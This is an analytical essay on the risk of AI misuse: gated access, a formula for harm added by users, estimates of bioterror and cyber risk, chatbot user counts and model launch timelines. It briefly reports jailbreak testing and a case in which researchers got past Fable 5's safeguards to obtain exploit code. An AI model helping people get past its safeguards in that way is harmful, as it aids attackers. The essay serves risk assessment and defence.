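In April 2026 OpenAI gave vetted security professionals a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer requests about hacking. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says that risk "isn't defined by the model alone" but also depends on who the user is, what the company knows about them and how much access they have. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

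On this view, a company can release a model to a billion people without much danger of serious misuse, as long as the few who would misuse it can't access its dangerous abilities. The number of users would then be a poor guide to the harm a release may cause.

### Developers and researchers who hold this view

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives similar reasons for releasing the same model in a public and a restricted version. The company thinks the model could help malicious people cause serious damage, and that the same question can be useful when a security professional or biologist asks it but dangerous when an attacker does. In the public version, an older and weaker model answers most requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions, so most users rarely notice it. Anthropic doesn't expect to prevent every jailbreak,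 but wants any that remain to be slow and costly enough that the company can catch them before people use them at scale.

To catch misuse, a company has to see what users are doing. Anthropic therefore keeps records of all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days. OpenAI says it may limit access to its more permissive models for customers who have arranged for it to keep no data, or who come through a third-party platform, where it knows less about who they are and what they want.

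The thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also depend on who gains what ability, and they don't mention the number of users. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it meaningfully helps novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) create a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. The framework covers severe harm, by which OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

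Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends monitoring dangerous capabilities and restricting them to vetted groups and uses. The philosophy paper *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that misuse risk depends centrally on who can misuse a model. It describes open weights as the most vulnerable form of release because they give the fullest access to anyone interested.

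Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, put the idea into mathematics. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Their model covers novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The yearly risk is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t on it, and f(t) describes how long people are prepared to spend. The developer estimates R with and without its AI assistant, and the difference is the harm the assistant adds.

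Safeguards reduce the risk in this model by delaying attackers. Suppose an attack would take three months with an unrestricted AI model and six months with one whose safeguards the attacker has to get around. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates that among people who would spend at least a month on a biological attack, 32% would keep going for three months and 16% for six. On those figures, the delay alone would halve the number who finish.

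The equation includes the number of attempts but not the number of users. Clymer and colleagues also assume that the number of attempts stays fixed, so the assistant never leads anyone to try who wouldn't have tried anyway. They call the equation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

### A formula for added harm

To see when the number of users matters, it helps to split attempts into the number of people with access and the share of them who are willing to cause harm. For each group of users:

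added harm = people with access × share willing to misuse × share whose harmful requests get the model's full capability × rise in chance of success × harm per success

Each term applies to the people left by the terms before it, so the third term is a share of the willing people, not of all users. The formula assumes one attempt per person in a given period, such as a year. To account for repeated attempts, it needs another term for attempts per person.

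| Term | Meaning | Measured or guessed? |
|---|---|---|
| People with access | Everyone in the group who can send requests to the model | Companies count their own users; numbers for unofficial channels are mostly guesses |
| Share willing | Those who would try to cause this particular harm during the period | A guess |
| Share getting full capability | Willing people who get past refusals, filters and account bans | Testers measure how hard the safeguards are to beat, but not how many attackers beat them |
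| Rise in chance of success | The misuse uplift the model provides | Trials measure parts of it; the rest is expert judgement |
| Harm per success | Average deaths or losses from a successful attempt | Partly measured for common crimes; a guess for catastrophes |

The share of people willing to try is probably the hardest to estimate. Righetti's best guess is that each year 0.3 per million people with PhDs in laboratory biology would try to make a virus to start an epidemic, compared with 0.03 per million people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering and 0.01 per million among everyone else. The range for the PhDs runs from 0.03 to 3 per million, a factor of a hundred.

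There are good reasons to think such people are rare. Most terrorists aren't trying to kill as many people as possible, bombs are easier to make, and a contagious disease could kill the terrorists' own supporters. But Righetti also cautions that some doomsday cults and other extremists might want an epidemic, that someone acting alone has fewer allies to worry about, and that public records may miss most attempts. The US has had about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or 0.3 a year, but some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year intended to use it.

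The average harm per success is also hard to estimate, because a few extreme cases can account for most of it. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) cites research on biological and chemical terrorism in which an attack that kills ten times as many people is still about a third as likely. If that pattern holds, the deadliest attacks account for most of the expected deaths, and a short record of mostly small attacks will make the average look too low.

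### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a public chat product has 1.2 billion users and an unmonitored channel, such as a forum that resells access to a model, has 5,000. People who seek unmonitored access are more likely to have something to hide, so a much larger share of the forum's users are willing to misuse the model. The forum's users also get more out of the model, perhaps because more of them already have some of the skills they need.

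| | Public product | Unmonitored channel |
|---|---|---|
| People with access | 1.2 billion | 5,000 |
| Willing to misuse | 1 in 100,000, or 12,000 people | 20%, or 1,000 people |
| Get full capability | 5% of those, or 600 people | 50% of those, or 500 people |
| Rise in chance of success | 0.1 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Extra successes | 0.6 | 25 |

The channel is 240,000 times smaller but adds about 40 times as many successful attacks. Similar numbers of willing people get full help in the two groups, so nearly all of the difference comes from how much the model helps each of them.

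The example shows that a small group can add more successes than a huge one, but it doesn't show that real small groups do. If 1 in 2,400 users of the public product were willing to misuse it, instead of 1 in 100,000, the two groups would add the same number of successes. Nobody knows much about how many users are willing, so an error of that size is quite possible.

### Harms limited by skill and harms limited by willingness

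Whether the number of users matters depends largely on what currently keeps a harm rare. A harm is limited by skill if most of the people who want to cause it would fail, as with engineering a virus. It is limited by willingness if most people could cause it but few want to, as with sending someone a threatening letter.

In *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson model a biological attack as a chain of steps. They assume that powerful attackers are much rarer than weak ones but more likely to succeed at each step. When the chain is long, a successful attack is more likely to come from a powerful attacker. As the number of steps falls, weak attackers quickly become the likelier source.

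Suppose an expert has a 90% chance of completing each step of an attack and a novice has a 30% chance. If the attack takes ten steps, one expert can expect 0.35 successes, while 10,000 novices can expect 0.06 between them. If it takes two steps, the expert can expect 0.81 successes and the novices 900.

Righetti's estimates suggest that AI could cause this kind of change. The PhDs make up about one in 1,500 people in the model, but when the central estimates are multiplied, they account for roughly two thirds of the expected attacks by people able to carry them out. Righetti then considers an AI system that enables ten more in every hundred science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus and helps attackers plan. With no safeguards, the PhDs' share would fall below a fifth, and the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to about 1%.

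This strengthens the case for gated access, because a model that can do this needs strict controls on who gets its full help. But it also weakens the case, because the number of people with access matters far more when a lack of skill no longer rules out most of them.

### When headcount dominates

The number of users matters most when a harm takes little skill once people have the model, safeguards miss it, and many people want to commit it. The next table uses different inputs for the public product in the invented example, but the unmonitored channel still adds 25 successes.

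| Change to the public product | Extra successes |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6 |
| Safeguards stop nobody | 12 |
| The model raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points | 30 |
| 1 in 1,000 users is willing | 60 |
| All three changes | 60,000 |

With all three changes, the channel can't match the alternative, because it would add only 250 successes even if all 5,000 of its users were willing and got full help.

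Making sexualised images of real people, as users did with the chatbot Grok, is close to this case, since AI lets people do it without knowing how to edit photos. Many scams are also close to it. Bengio and colleagues say that such harms are well documented but that systematic data on how common and serious they are remain limited.

Cyberattacks seem to fall in between. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) modelled nine kinds of attack, estimating how AI changes the number of attackers, their attempts, their chance of success and the damage they do. AI increased total risk in seven of the nine, and none of the four factors was the main reason across them. Nor did AI consistently help amateurs more than experts, or the reverse.

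These results are tentative. Nine human experts made estimates for only one kind of attack, and language models simulating experts supplied estimates for the others. The humans disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. Still, their results don't support the idea that the number of attackers can be ignored.

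### Objections

A billion users will include some dangerous people whom nobody has identified. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that if many people have a tool capable of catastrophic harm, just one of them might be enough to cause that harm. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to technological limits and says that many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if they had the means.

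Even Righetti's lowest rate, 0.01 per million per year, gives 12 people a year among 1.2 billion users. Most would fail, with or without AI. But vetting applicants for a restricted model does not find these 12, who already have accounts on the public one. The safety of a mass release therefore depends on the public model's safeguards. If the number of willing users doubles, the safeguards have to let through half as large a share of them to keep the risk the same.

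Many small harms can also add up to a large one. If each of the 60,000 extra successes were a fraud costing the victim $2,000, the total would be $120 million, as much as 25 thefts of $4.8 million each. OpenAI says that its safeguards also deal with harms too small to count as severe, but its capability thresholds are not designed around them. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) sensibly gives priority to quick response and containment for harms that are frequent and spread fast. For harms that could be widespread and irreversible, it recommends tests and capability thresholds before deployment.

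A more basic problem is that the shares in the formula may change as more people get access. Clymer and colleagues point out that a larger pool of users will find and share more jailbreaks, which attackers can use. In one of their simulations, the risk took three months to pass the developer's limit after safeguards suddenly failed, which left time to fix them or restrict access. The delay was long because the simulated attacks were slow, so an attack that takes an afternoon would leave almost no time to respond.

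AI can also make more people willing to attempt misuse. In *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026), an interview study of people who work on online safety, one participant suggested that scams are now so easy that people who weren't fraudsters may be tempted. Righetti allows for a similar effect by doubling the share of non-PhDs who would attempt a biological attack once AI makes success more likely. If this is right, assuming a fixed number of attempts makes models look safer than they are.

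OpenAI doubts that confining the best models to a small group would help much. Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, says in Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) that malicious groups "don't need the most advanced frontier models to cause real harm", because mid-tier systems are already useful to them. The company would rather equip trusted defenders faster than attackers can adapt, so it wants thousands of verified people in its programme. The formula counts the attacks a model adds without subtracting those it helps defenders prevent.

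## How many people use these products, and what the counts include

The number of people with access to a model is the first term in the formula for added harm, and the only one that companies seem to publish. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. This figure is a good estimate of how many accounts OpenAI can move to a new default model overnight, but a less reliable one of how many people have access, since anyone in a country that OpenAI serves can open a free account. It also doesn't show what people want the model for.

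### ChatGPT's figures since 2022

On 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT launched, Sam Altman announced that it had passed one million users. People had to register to try it, so this was a count of sign-ups, including people who used it once and never came back.

The famous estimate that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months came from analysts at the bank UBS, not from OpenAI. They used data from Similarweb, a firm that measures web traffic, as Hu (2023) reported in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*. Urgent Communications' *ChatGPT may be fastest-growing app of all time, UBS Says* gives the underlying figure of 123 million unique visitors to the site in January 2023, up 116% from December. News coverage called these visitors "monthly active users", although some may have opened the page and left without typing anything. The site had about 13 million visitors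 on an average day, so the average visitor came on only about three days that month.

In November 2023, Altman said ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users. He repeated the 2023 figure on stage two years later, as Willison (2025) recorded in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*. ChatGPT had almost certainly grown a lot since January 2023, although UBS estimated the same number of users for that month. UBS counted monthly users, and a weekly count in January would have missed many people who used ChatGPT less than once a week.

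Most of OpenAI's later figures are weekly too. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion* and The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) together give the figures from February 2025 to February 2026.

| Date | Users | What the figure counts | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 1 million | Registered users | Altman |
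| January 2023 | 100 million | Monthly users, estimated from web traffic | UBS |
| November 2023 | 100 million | Weekly users of ChatGPT | Altman |
| August 2024 | 200 million | Weekly users of ChatGPT | OpenAI |
| December 2024 | 300 million | Weekly users of ChatGPT | Altman |
| February 2025 | 400 million | Weekly users of ChatGPT | OpenAI |
| March 2025 | 500 million | Weekly users of ChatGPT | OpenAI |
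| August 2025 | 700 million | Weekly users of ChatGPT | OpenAI |
| October 2025 | 800 million | Weekly users of ChatGPT | Altman |
| February 2026 | 900 million | Weekly users of ChatGPT | OpenAI |
| July 2026 | Over 1 billion | "Active users" of OpenAI's models, no period given | OpenAI |
| August 2026 | 1 billion | Weekly users of ChatGPT | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion | "Collective" weekly users | OpenAI |
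| December 2026 | 1.2 billion | Weekly users of ChatGPT | OpenAI |

The wording stays the same from November 2023 to February 2026, so that part of the series is probably comparable. It shows growth slowing. ChatGPT added 300 million weekly users in the six months to August 2025 and 200 million in the next six. The next 100 million took almost six months.

On 28 July 2026, The Information reported that ChatGPT was close to a billion weekly users, a number OpenAI had aimed internally to reach by the end of 2025. Three days later, OpenAI announced that its models reached "more than one billion active users", without saying whether "active" meant weekly or monthly. According to AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), this count covered all of the company's AI products, including Codex and a newer product called ChatGPT Work. According to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached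 a billion weekly users in under four years*, ChatGPT alone passed a billion weekly users in August, on a date that reports put anywhere from the 6th to the middle of the month.

The September figure is harder to interpret because "collective" could mean that OpenAI added up several products. However, Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) attributes the 1.2 billion to ChatGPT itself and lists over 35 million weekly users of ChatGPT Work and Codex separately. The difference is small, since 35 million is only about 3% of 1.2 billion.

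The speed of the increase is harder to explain. OpenAI's figure rose by about 200 million in roughly six weeks, after taking almost six months to rise by 100 million. Students returning in September and rounding may each explain some of this. Weekly figures are also easier to make look good than monthly ones. Mobile Dev Memo's *The WAU effect* points out that a company has more freedom to choose the period it reports, and can time new releases to fall within it. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this. But it was still reporting about 1.2 billion in December, so the rapid growth seems to have stopped as suddenly as it began. An unusually busy week in September or a wider definition of a user would fit this pattern.

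Subscriber counts also differ in what they include. Faisal (2026) notes in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* that the 100 million paying subscribers OpenAI announced in December include business plans, which February's 50 million left out. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* reports over 9 million paying business users in February. Counting business plans in both months, the total grew by about 70% rather than doubling.

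Even with these doubts, ChatGPT reached a billion users faster than the big social networks did. The News in Data counts about 44 months from launch, against 49 for TikTok, 92 for Instagram and 103 for Facebook. ChatGPT's figure is for weekly users, and a billion of those is harder to reach than the billion monthly users counted for the others. But TikTok was ahead at the same age for the first two and a half years, so ChatGPT's early growth was less exceptional than its reputation suggests.

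### OpenAI's study of its own users

*How People Use ChatGPT* is the most detailed account of who these users are. The National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organisation, published it as a working paper in September 2025. OpenAI's economists wrote it with David Deming of Harvard. They drew 1.58 million messages at random from over 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and July 2025, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. All the messages came from logged-in adults on consumer plans.

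Software removed personal information from the messages, and AI models then sorted them by topic and purpose, without anyone reading them. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* describes how the researchers linked the messages to other data about users in a secure system that ran only approved queries and gave results only for groups of at least 100 people. This protects privacy, but it means the study can show what is common among large groups, not what a handful of unusual users are doing.

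By July 2025, 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week, according to the paper's opening lines, quoted in National Review. That averages about 26 messages per person, or fewer than four a day. Most people probably send fewer, because a minority sends so many of the messages. Harvard Gazette (2025) reports that adults aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half. Messages per person were also rising. PPC Land reports that weekly messages grew by more than 500% in the year to July 2025, while weekly users grew about three and a half times.

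The paper also found that ChatGPT was growing faster in poorer countries. According to OpenAI, by May 2025 the growth rate in the lowest-income countries was more than four times that in the highest-income ones, and growth was especially strong in countries with a GDP of $10,000 to $40,000 per person.

Use can grow faster in poorer countries than in richer ones while the gap between them widens. If use rises from 1% to 3% of adults in a poor country and from 20% to 30% in a rich one, it has grown four times as fast in the poor country, but the gap has widened from 19 percentage points to 27.

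The same caution applies to OpenAI Signals, a data series the company now updates regularly. In its June 2026 analysis, OpenAI finds the fastest growth since July 2023 in Africa and Asia, and in countries that score lower on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. But the charts show each region's growth relative to its own starting point, not how many users it has. The finding that over half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English is more informative.

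Outsiders can check little of this. *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026) notes that almost everything known about what ChatGPT's users do comes from OpenAI's own aggregate reports. Researchers can also ask users to donate their conversations, but before this paper they had done so only in Europe and the US, where growth is now slower.

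### Gemini, Meta AI and Claude

Meta AI and Google's Gemini each reached a billion users faster than ChatGPT, by their owners' counts. Meta AI took 20 months and Gemini about 41, according to The News in Data. Both companies counted monthly users, and both built their assistants into software that people already had. Meta used WhatsApp and Instagram, and Google used Android phones.

It's hard to say who counts as a user when chatbots are built into other apps. People who go to ChatGPT's website have chosen to use a chatbot, but someone who types a friend's name into WhatsApp's search bar may get a reply from Meta AI without wanting one. Companies rarely publish their rules for counting such people. For example, xAI's chatbot Grok had 117 million monthly users in March 2026, but the stock market filing that gives this number doesn't show how people who use Grok inside the social network X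 were counted. Meta hasn't updated its total for Meta AI since May 2025.

Outside firms apply the same method to every product when they estimate usage. In May 2026, the analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT had about 1.1 billion monthly users and Gemini had 662 million. Google announced 900 million for Gemini that month, over a third more. The gap could exist because Sensor Tower misses some uses of Gemini or because Google defines a user more broadly, and the two figures alone aren't enough to tell which.

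Claude's user numbers are the most uncertain, because Anthropic had published no total by October 2026. Sensor Tower estimated 245 million monthly users in May. Similarweb estimated 157 million in August for the mobile app alone, up from 9 million a year earlier. Both estimates imply that Claude has become a mass-market product, but surveys of Americans only partly support this.

### What surveys find

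In early March 2026, Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked 2,021 US adults which AI services they had used in the past week. Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026) reports that half had used at least one. ChatGPT was the most used, at 31%, followed by Gemini at 21%, Microsoft's Copilot at 11% and Meta AI at 8%. The full questionnaire from Ipsos (2026) lists Grok at 5% and Claude at 3%.

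This was a probability survey. Ipsos recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random, so people can't sign themselves up. This matters because people who volunteer for online polls may use more technology than average. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2025) describes the organization's earlier poll, an online survey by another firm, weighted to represent registered voters. In that poll, 3,382 of 5,660 respondents (60%) had used AI in the past week. The two surveys used different methods, so the difference between 60% and the later 50% doesn't show that use fell over the three months between them.

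For *Polling on AI usage* (2026), Epoch AI asked anyone who chose Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok or Perplexity a follow-up question about how they had used it. The companies behind these products build AI into other services, so people may tick "Gemini" because they use Google or "Meta AI" because they use Instagram. The follow-up question helps to separate them from people who actually used the AI.

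It also shows that usage figures depend heavily on what counts as use. Of the people who had used Gemini, 47% saw its summaries in Google's search results, and 61% of Copilot's users had it inside programs such as Word, Excel or Teams. If search summaries were excluded and none of that 47% used Gemini in any other way, its share of adults would fall from 21% to about 11%. The true share for deliberate use is probably between these figures.

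The other precaution was to list a service that doesn't exist, "Clarity AI", and remove respondents who claimed to use it. The first wave had 25 such respondents. Keeping them would have made little difference to ChatGPT's share, since over 600 respondents had used it, but only about 60 had used Claude. If all 25 had ticked Claude as well, its share would have been over 4% instead of 3%.

In two further survey waves, Claude was at 4.4% in mid-March and 4.3% in early April. Epoch AI calls the rise statistically significant, but says it would not be after correcting for testing all ten services at once. A cautious estimate is that 3% to 4% of US adults used Claude in a given week that spring.

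Other surveys give higher numbers, partly because their questions differ or they were conducted later. In Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), 44% of respondents said they "ever use" ChatGPT. SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) found that 65% of US adults had used an AI platform in the past week. PPC Land gives the share for each service.

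| Survey | Date | Period | Gemini | Copilot | Meta AI | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | Ever use | 24% | 17% | 14% | 6% |
| Epoch AI and Ipsos | March 2026 | Past week | 21% | 11% | 8% | 3% |
| SSRS | May 2026 | Past week | 38% | 17% | 14% | 9% |

The 15-point difference between SSRS and Ipsos may mostly reflect growth rather than a difference in method. PPC Land reports that weekly users in the SSRS series rose by 36 million in three months. With around 270 million adults in the US, this puts the February figure at about 52%, close to what Ipsos found in March. In the same three months, Gemini rose from 25% to 38% and Claude from 4% to 9%. These changes are very large for three months, so it would help to see another survey repeat them. Epoch AI began a monthly series in October 2026, but warns that changes in question wording may affect comparisons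 with its earlier polls.

The outside estimates for Claude look rather high compared with the surveys. If 9% of US adults used it weekly in May, that was about 24 million people, or a tenth of Sensor Tower's worldwide total. The Ipsos figures from March and April would put the number at 8 to 12 million. Sensor Tower's total could still be right, but Claude would need a great many users in other countries and many who open it only once or twice a month.

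### Accounts, single messages and missing countries

Companies mostly count accounts, so their totals can differ from those of surveys, which count people. A teacher who has one ChatGPT account at school and another at home can appear twice in OpenAI's total, and a couple who share a login appear once. People who use ChatGPT without logging in are even harder to count, because the same person on a phone and a laptop looks like two people.

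The survey's 31% of US adults comes to about 84 million people. A rough estimate using Epoch AI's method, which is based on website visits, gives about 141 million US users. It assumes that the US share from April 2025 still applied to the 900 million weekly users of February 2026. Duplicate accounts may explain part of the gap, as may teenagers, whom the survey didn't ask, and people who forgot that they had used ChatGPT. Americans may also visit more often than other users, and their share of the total has probably fallen since 2025 as ChatGPT spread elsewhere. Other estimates of a country's users from web traffic could be wrong by a similar amount.

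In Signals, one message is enough to make someone an active user, so the count is a poor measure of how much people use ChatGPT. The choice of week can also affect the count. January's figure covers Christmas to New Year's Eve, when most students and office workers are on holiday.

Monthly counts are even easier to reach than weekly ones, so Gemini's billion monthly users and ChatGPT's billion weekly users are not equivalent. According to The Next Web, ChatGPT first reached a billion monthly users in June 2026. That was about two months before it reached a billion weekly users. The gap between monthly and weekly counts is likely to be larger for a product that people come across by chance in other apps, because fewer of them have a reason to return within days.

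Signals leaves out users under 18 and countries where ChatGPT doesn't operate, such as China and Russia. OpenAI doesn't define its headline totals, so they may include some of these people. Users in China who get around the block might appear as residents of another country, or not at all if they go through a reseller. This error is small for most purposes but could be serious when studying misuse, since some of the groups that governments worry about most work from these countries.

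### Banned accounts

OpenAI's finding that people send 50% more messages a day after six months comes from a sample of 0.1% of users who opened accounts between October 2025 and May 2026. The company excluded banned users, which makes sense for a study of ordinary habits because a banned account stops sending messages for reasons unrelated to how useful ChatGPT is.

The published data on ChatGPT use exclude banned accounts, which are the ones most relevant to misuse. Without them, the data can't show how long these people used ChatGPT before OpenAI caught them, whether they moved on to more demanding tasks as they learned what it could do, or how much they had already got from it by then. The data may also count some people who misuse ChatGPT as ordinary users, because a person who loses one account can open another, and anyone OpenAI hasn't caught is still in the sample.

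Including banned accounts when drawing the sample wouldn't help much on its own. If 100 million people opened accounts in the period and OpenAI banned one in 10,000, a 0.1% sample would contain about ten banned accounts. To learn how misuse develops, OpenAI would have to study all of its banned accounts separately from the sample and publish what it found.

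## Who gets a new model on launch day

OpenAI can move more than a billion people to a new model in a day, but none of its main launches in the second half of 2026 gave free users its strongest model. Some of those launches started with a few dozen organisations or fewer.

The wait for general release starts when the developer or its partners first use a model and ends when anyone willing to pay can use it. A long wait at this stage gives defenders time to prepare. Free users then wait until the model becomes the free default. A long wait for them limits the number of users, but it hardly slows an attacker who can afford a $20 subscription.

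### Eleven launches compared

| Model | First release | API customers in general | Free chat users |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022: anyone who signed up | March 2023 | Same day |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023: ChatGPT Plus subscribers, and developers from a waiting list | July 2023 | May 2024, as GPT-4o |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024: ChatGPT users and API customers | Same day | From the same day, with a message limit |
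| o1-preview | 12 September 2024: Plus and Team subscribers, and the API's biggest spenders | In stages over the following months | o3-mini instead, in January 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025: ChatGPT users and API customers | Same day | Same day, with a message limit |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025: Gemini app users and API customers | Same day | Same day, with a limit; Gemini 3 Flash became the default in December |
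| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026: about 50 organisations | Fable 5 instead, in June 2026 | Not on offer |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026: subscribers and API customers | Same day | Not on offer at launch |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June 2026: about 20 approved partners | 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest version, in August |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026: selected organisations | Within days | GPT-6 Luna instead, in October |
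| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026: subscribers and API customers | Same day | Not on offer at launch |

API customers now wait much less for new models than they used to. They waited three months for the model behind ChatGPT and nearly four for GPT-4, but only days for GPT-6 Astra. They got GPT-6.2 Astra on the day OpenAI announced it.

Free users' waits show no such trend. They got the newest model immediately when ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5 launched, but waited 14 months for a model comparable to GPT-4. In 2026 they waited about four weeks after the general release of GPT-5.6 and five weeks after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, and both times they got a smaller model with the same version number.

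The wait for general release is harder to measure, because developers rarely announce when they start using a model. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, seven months before release, according to OpenAI's documentation. Some of the public had also unknowingly used it before release. On the day OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft revealed that its new Bing chatbot had been running on an early version for five weeks.

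GPT-5.6 also had outside users before its official preview, which came 13 days before the general release. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quotes Pietro Schirano, the head of a software company, who had been testing the model "for months" by the general release. Another tester, Theo Browne, complained that he had lost access for a while.

### How GPT-5 replaced the default

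On 7 August 2025 OpenAI began making GPT-5 the default model for ChatGPT's roughly 700 million weekly users. Free users and most subscribers were due to get the new model straight away, and business and university accounts a week later. OpenAI also removed the older models, including GPT-4o, from the menu, so users couldn't switch back.

The next day Sam Altman posted a list of problems and fixes on X. GPT-5's router had been broken for a large part of the first day, and he admitted that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber." A count of GPT-5 users on that day would therefore have included many people who were getting weaker answers than the model could give.

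Altman also wrote that the rollout was taking longer than planned, and that API traffic had about doubled in 24 hours. API customers normally choose their model, so they hadn't received GPT-5 as a new default. Developers often run a new model through thousands of test questions before deciding whether to switch, and a few large customers doing this can produce a lot of traffic, so the doubling doesn't mean that twice as many customers were using the API.

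OpenAI hadn't expected some users to be so attached to GPT-4o. Many complained that GPT-5 was colder, and some said they had lost a companion. Within a day Altman promised to let Plus subscribers use the old model again, and within a week it was available to paying users, but not to free users.

When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, only 0.1% of users were still choosing it on a given day. The share was higher among people who had the choice, since the great majority of users were on the free plan and did not. Still, the figure suggests that nearly everyone uses the default model, including most of those who could pick another.

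The GPT-5 launch is the best example in the table of a new model reaching users almost immediately. Within a few days, it greatly increased the share of users who had tried a reasoning model. It was also the last OpenAI launch in the table to give free users the new flagship on the first day.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic instead limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. After using the model internally for at least six weeks, the company gave about 50 organisations access in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, a programme for people who defend software and infrastructure against cyberattacks. Information about the model's capabilities was public, but by June only about 200 organisations could use it.

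On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, with safeguards that the company considered strong enough for general use. The public got this level of ability about two months after the first partners did, and more than three months after Anthropic's own staff. Fable 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

API customers had full access to Fable 5 from the first day. Pro, Max, Team and some Enterprise subscriptions included the model for two weeks, after which subscribers were to pay extra for it. Anthropic said this was because it was short of computing capacity, and that it would make the model a standard part of subscriptions when it could. Computing capacity can thus limit who gets a hosted model even when the developer considers it safe.

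Users get a notice when Fable 5's classifiers pass a risky request to the older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one).

Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to catch some harmless requests, which its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as a safety margin. If a classifier blocks only clearly dangerous requests, a user who finds an unusual wording that slips past it may get dangerous help. If it also blocks a wide band of probably innocent requests, that user is more likely to get something from that band, such as routine advice on fixing a bug. The drawback is that honest programmers and biologists run into the filters more often.

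The margin was very wide in biology. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but with Fable 5 it sent most biology and chemistry requests to the older model. One reason was a test involving adeno-associated viruses, which doctors use to deliver gene therapies. Mythos-class models were better than specialized protein software at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's shell, although Anthropic hadn't trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

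Before release, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. They found none, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short testing period.

The version for Glasswing partners, Mythos 5, lacked the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic also planned a programme to give selected biologists the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cybersecurity safeguards. Different groups of users would then get one of three sets of abilities from the same model.

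### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using it or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June.

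*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the order was an export control directive from the Department of Commerce. Export controls mostly restrict what companies send abroad, but American rules can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. This is probably why the order depended on nationality rather than location. Anthropic's statement refers to "national security authorities" but doesn't name a law.

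The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order didn't cover. Its other models stayed available.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later traced it to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

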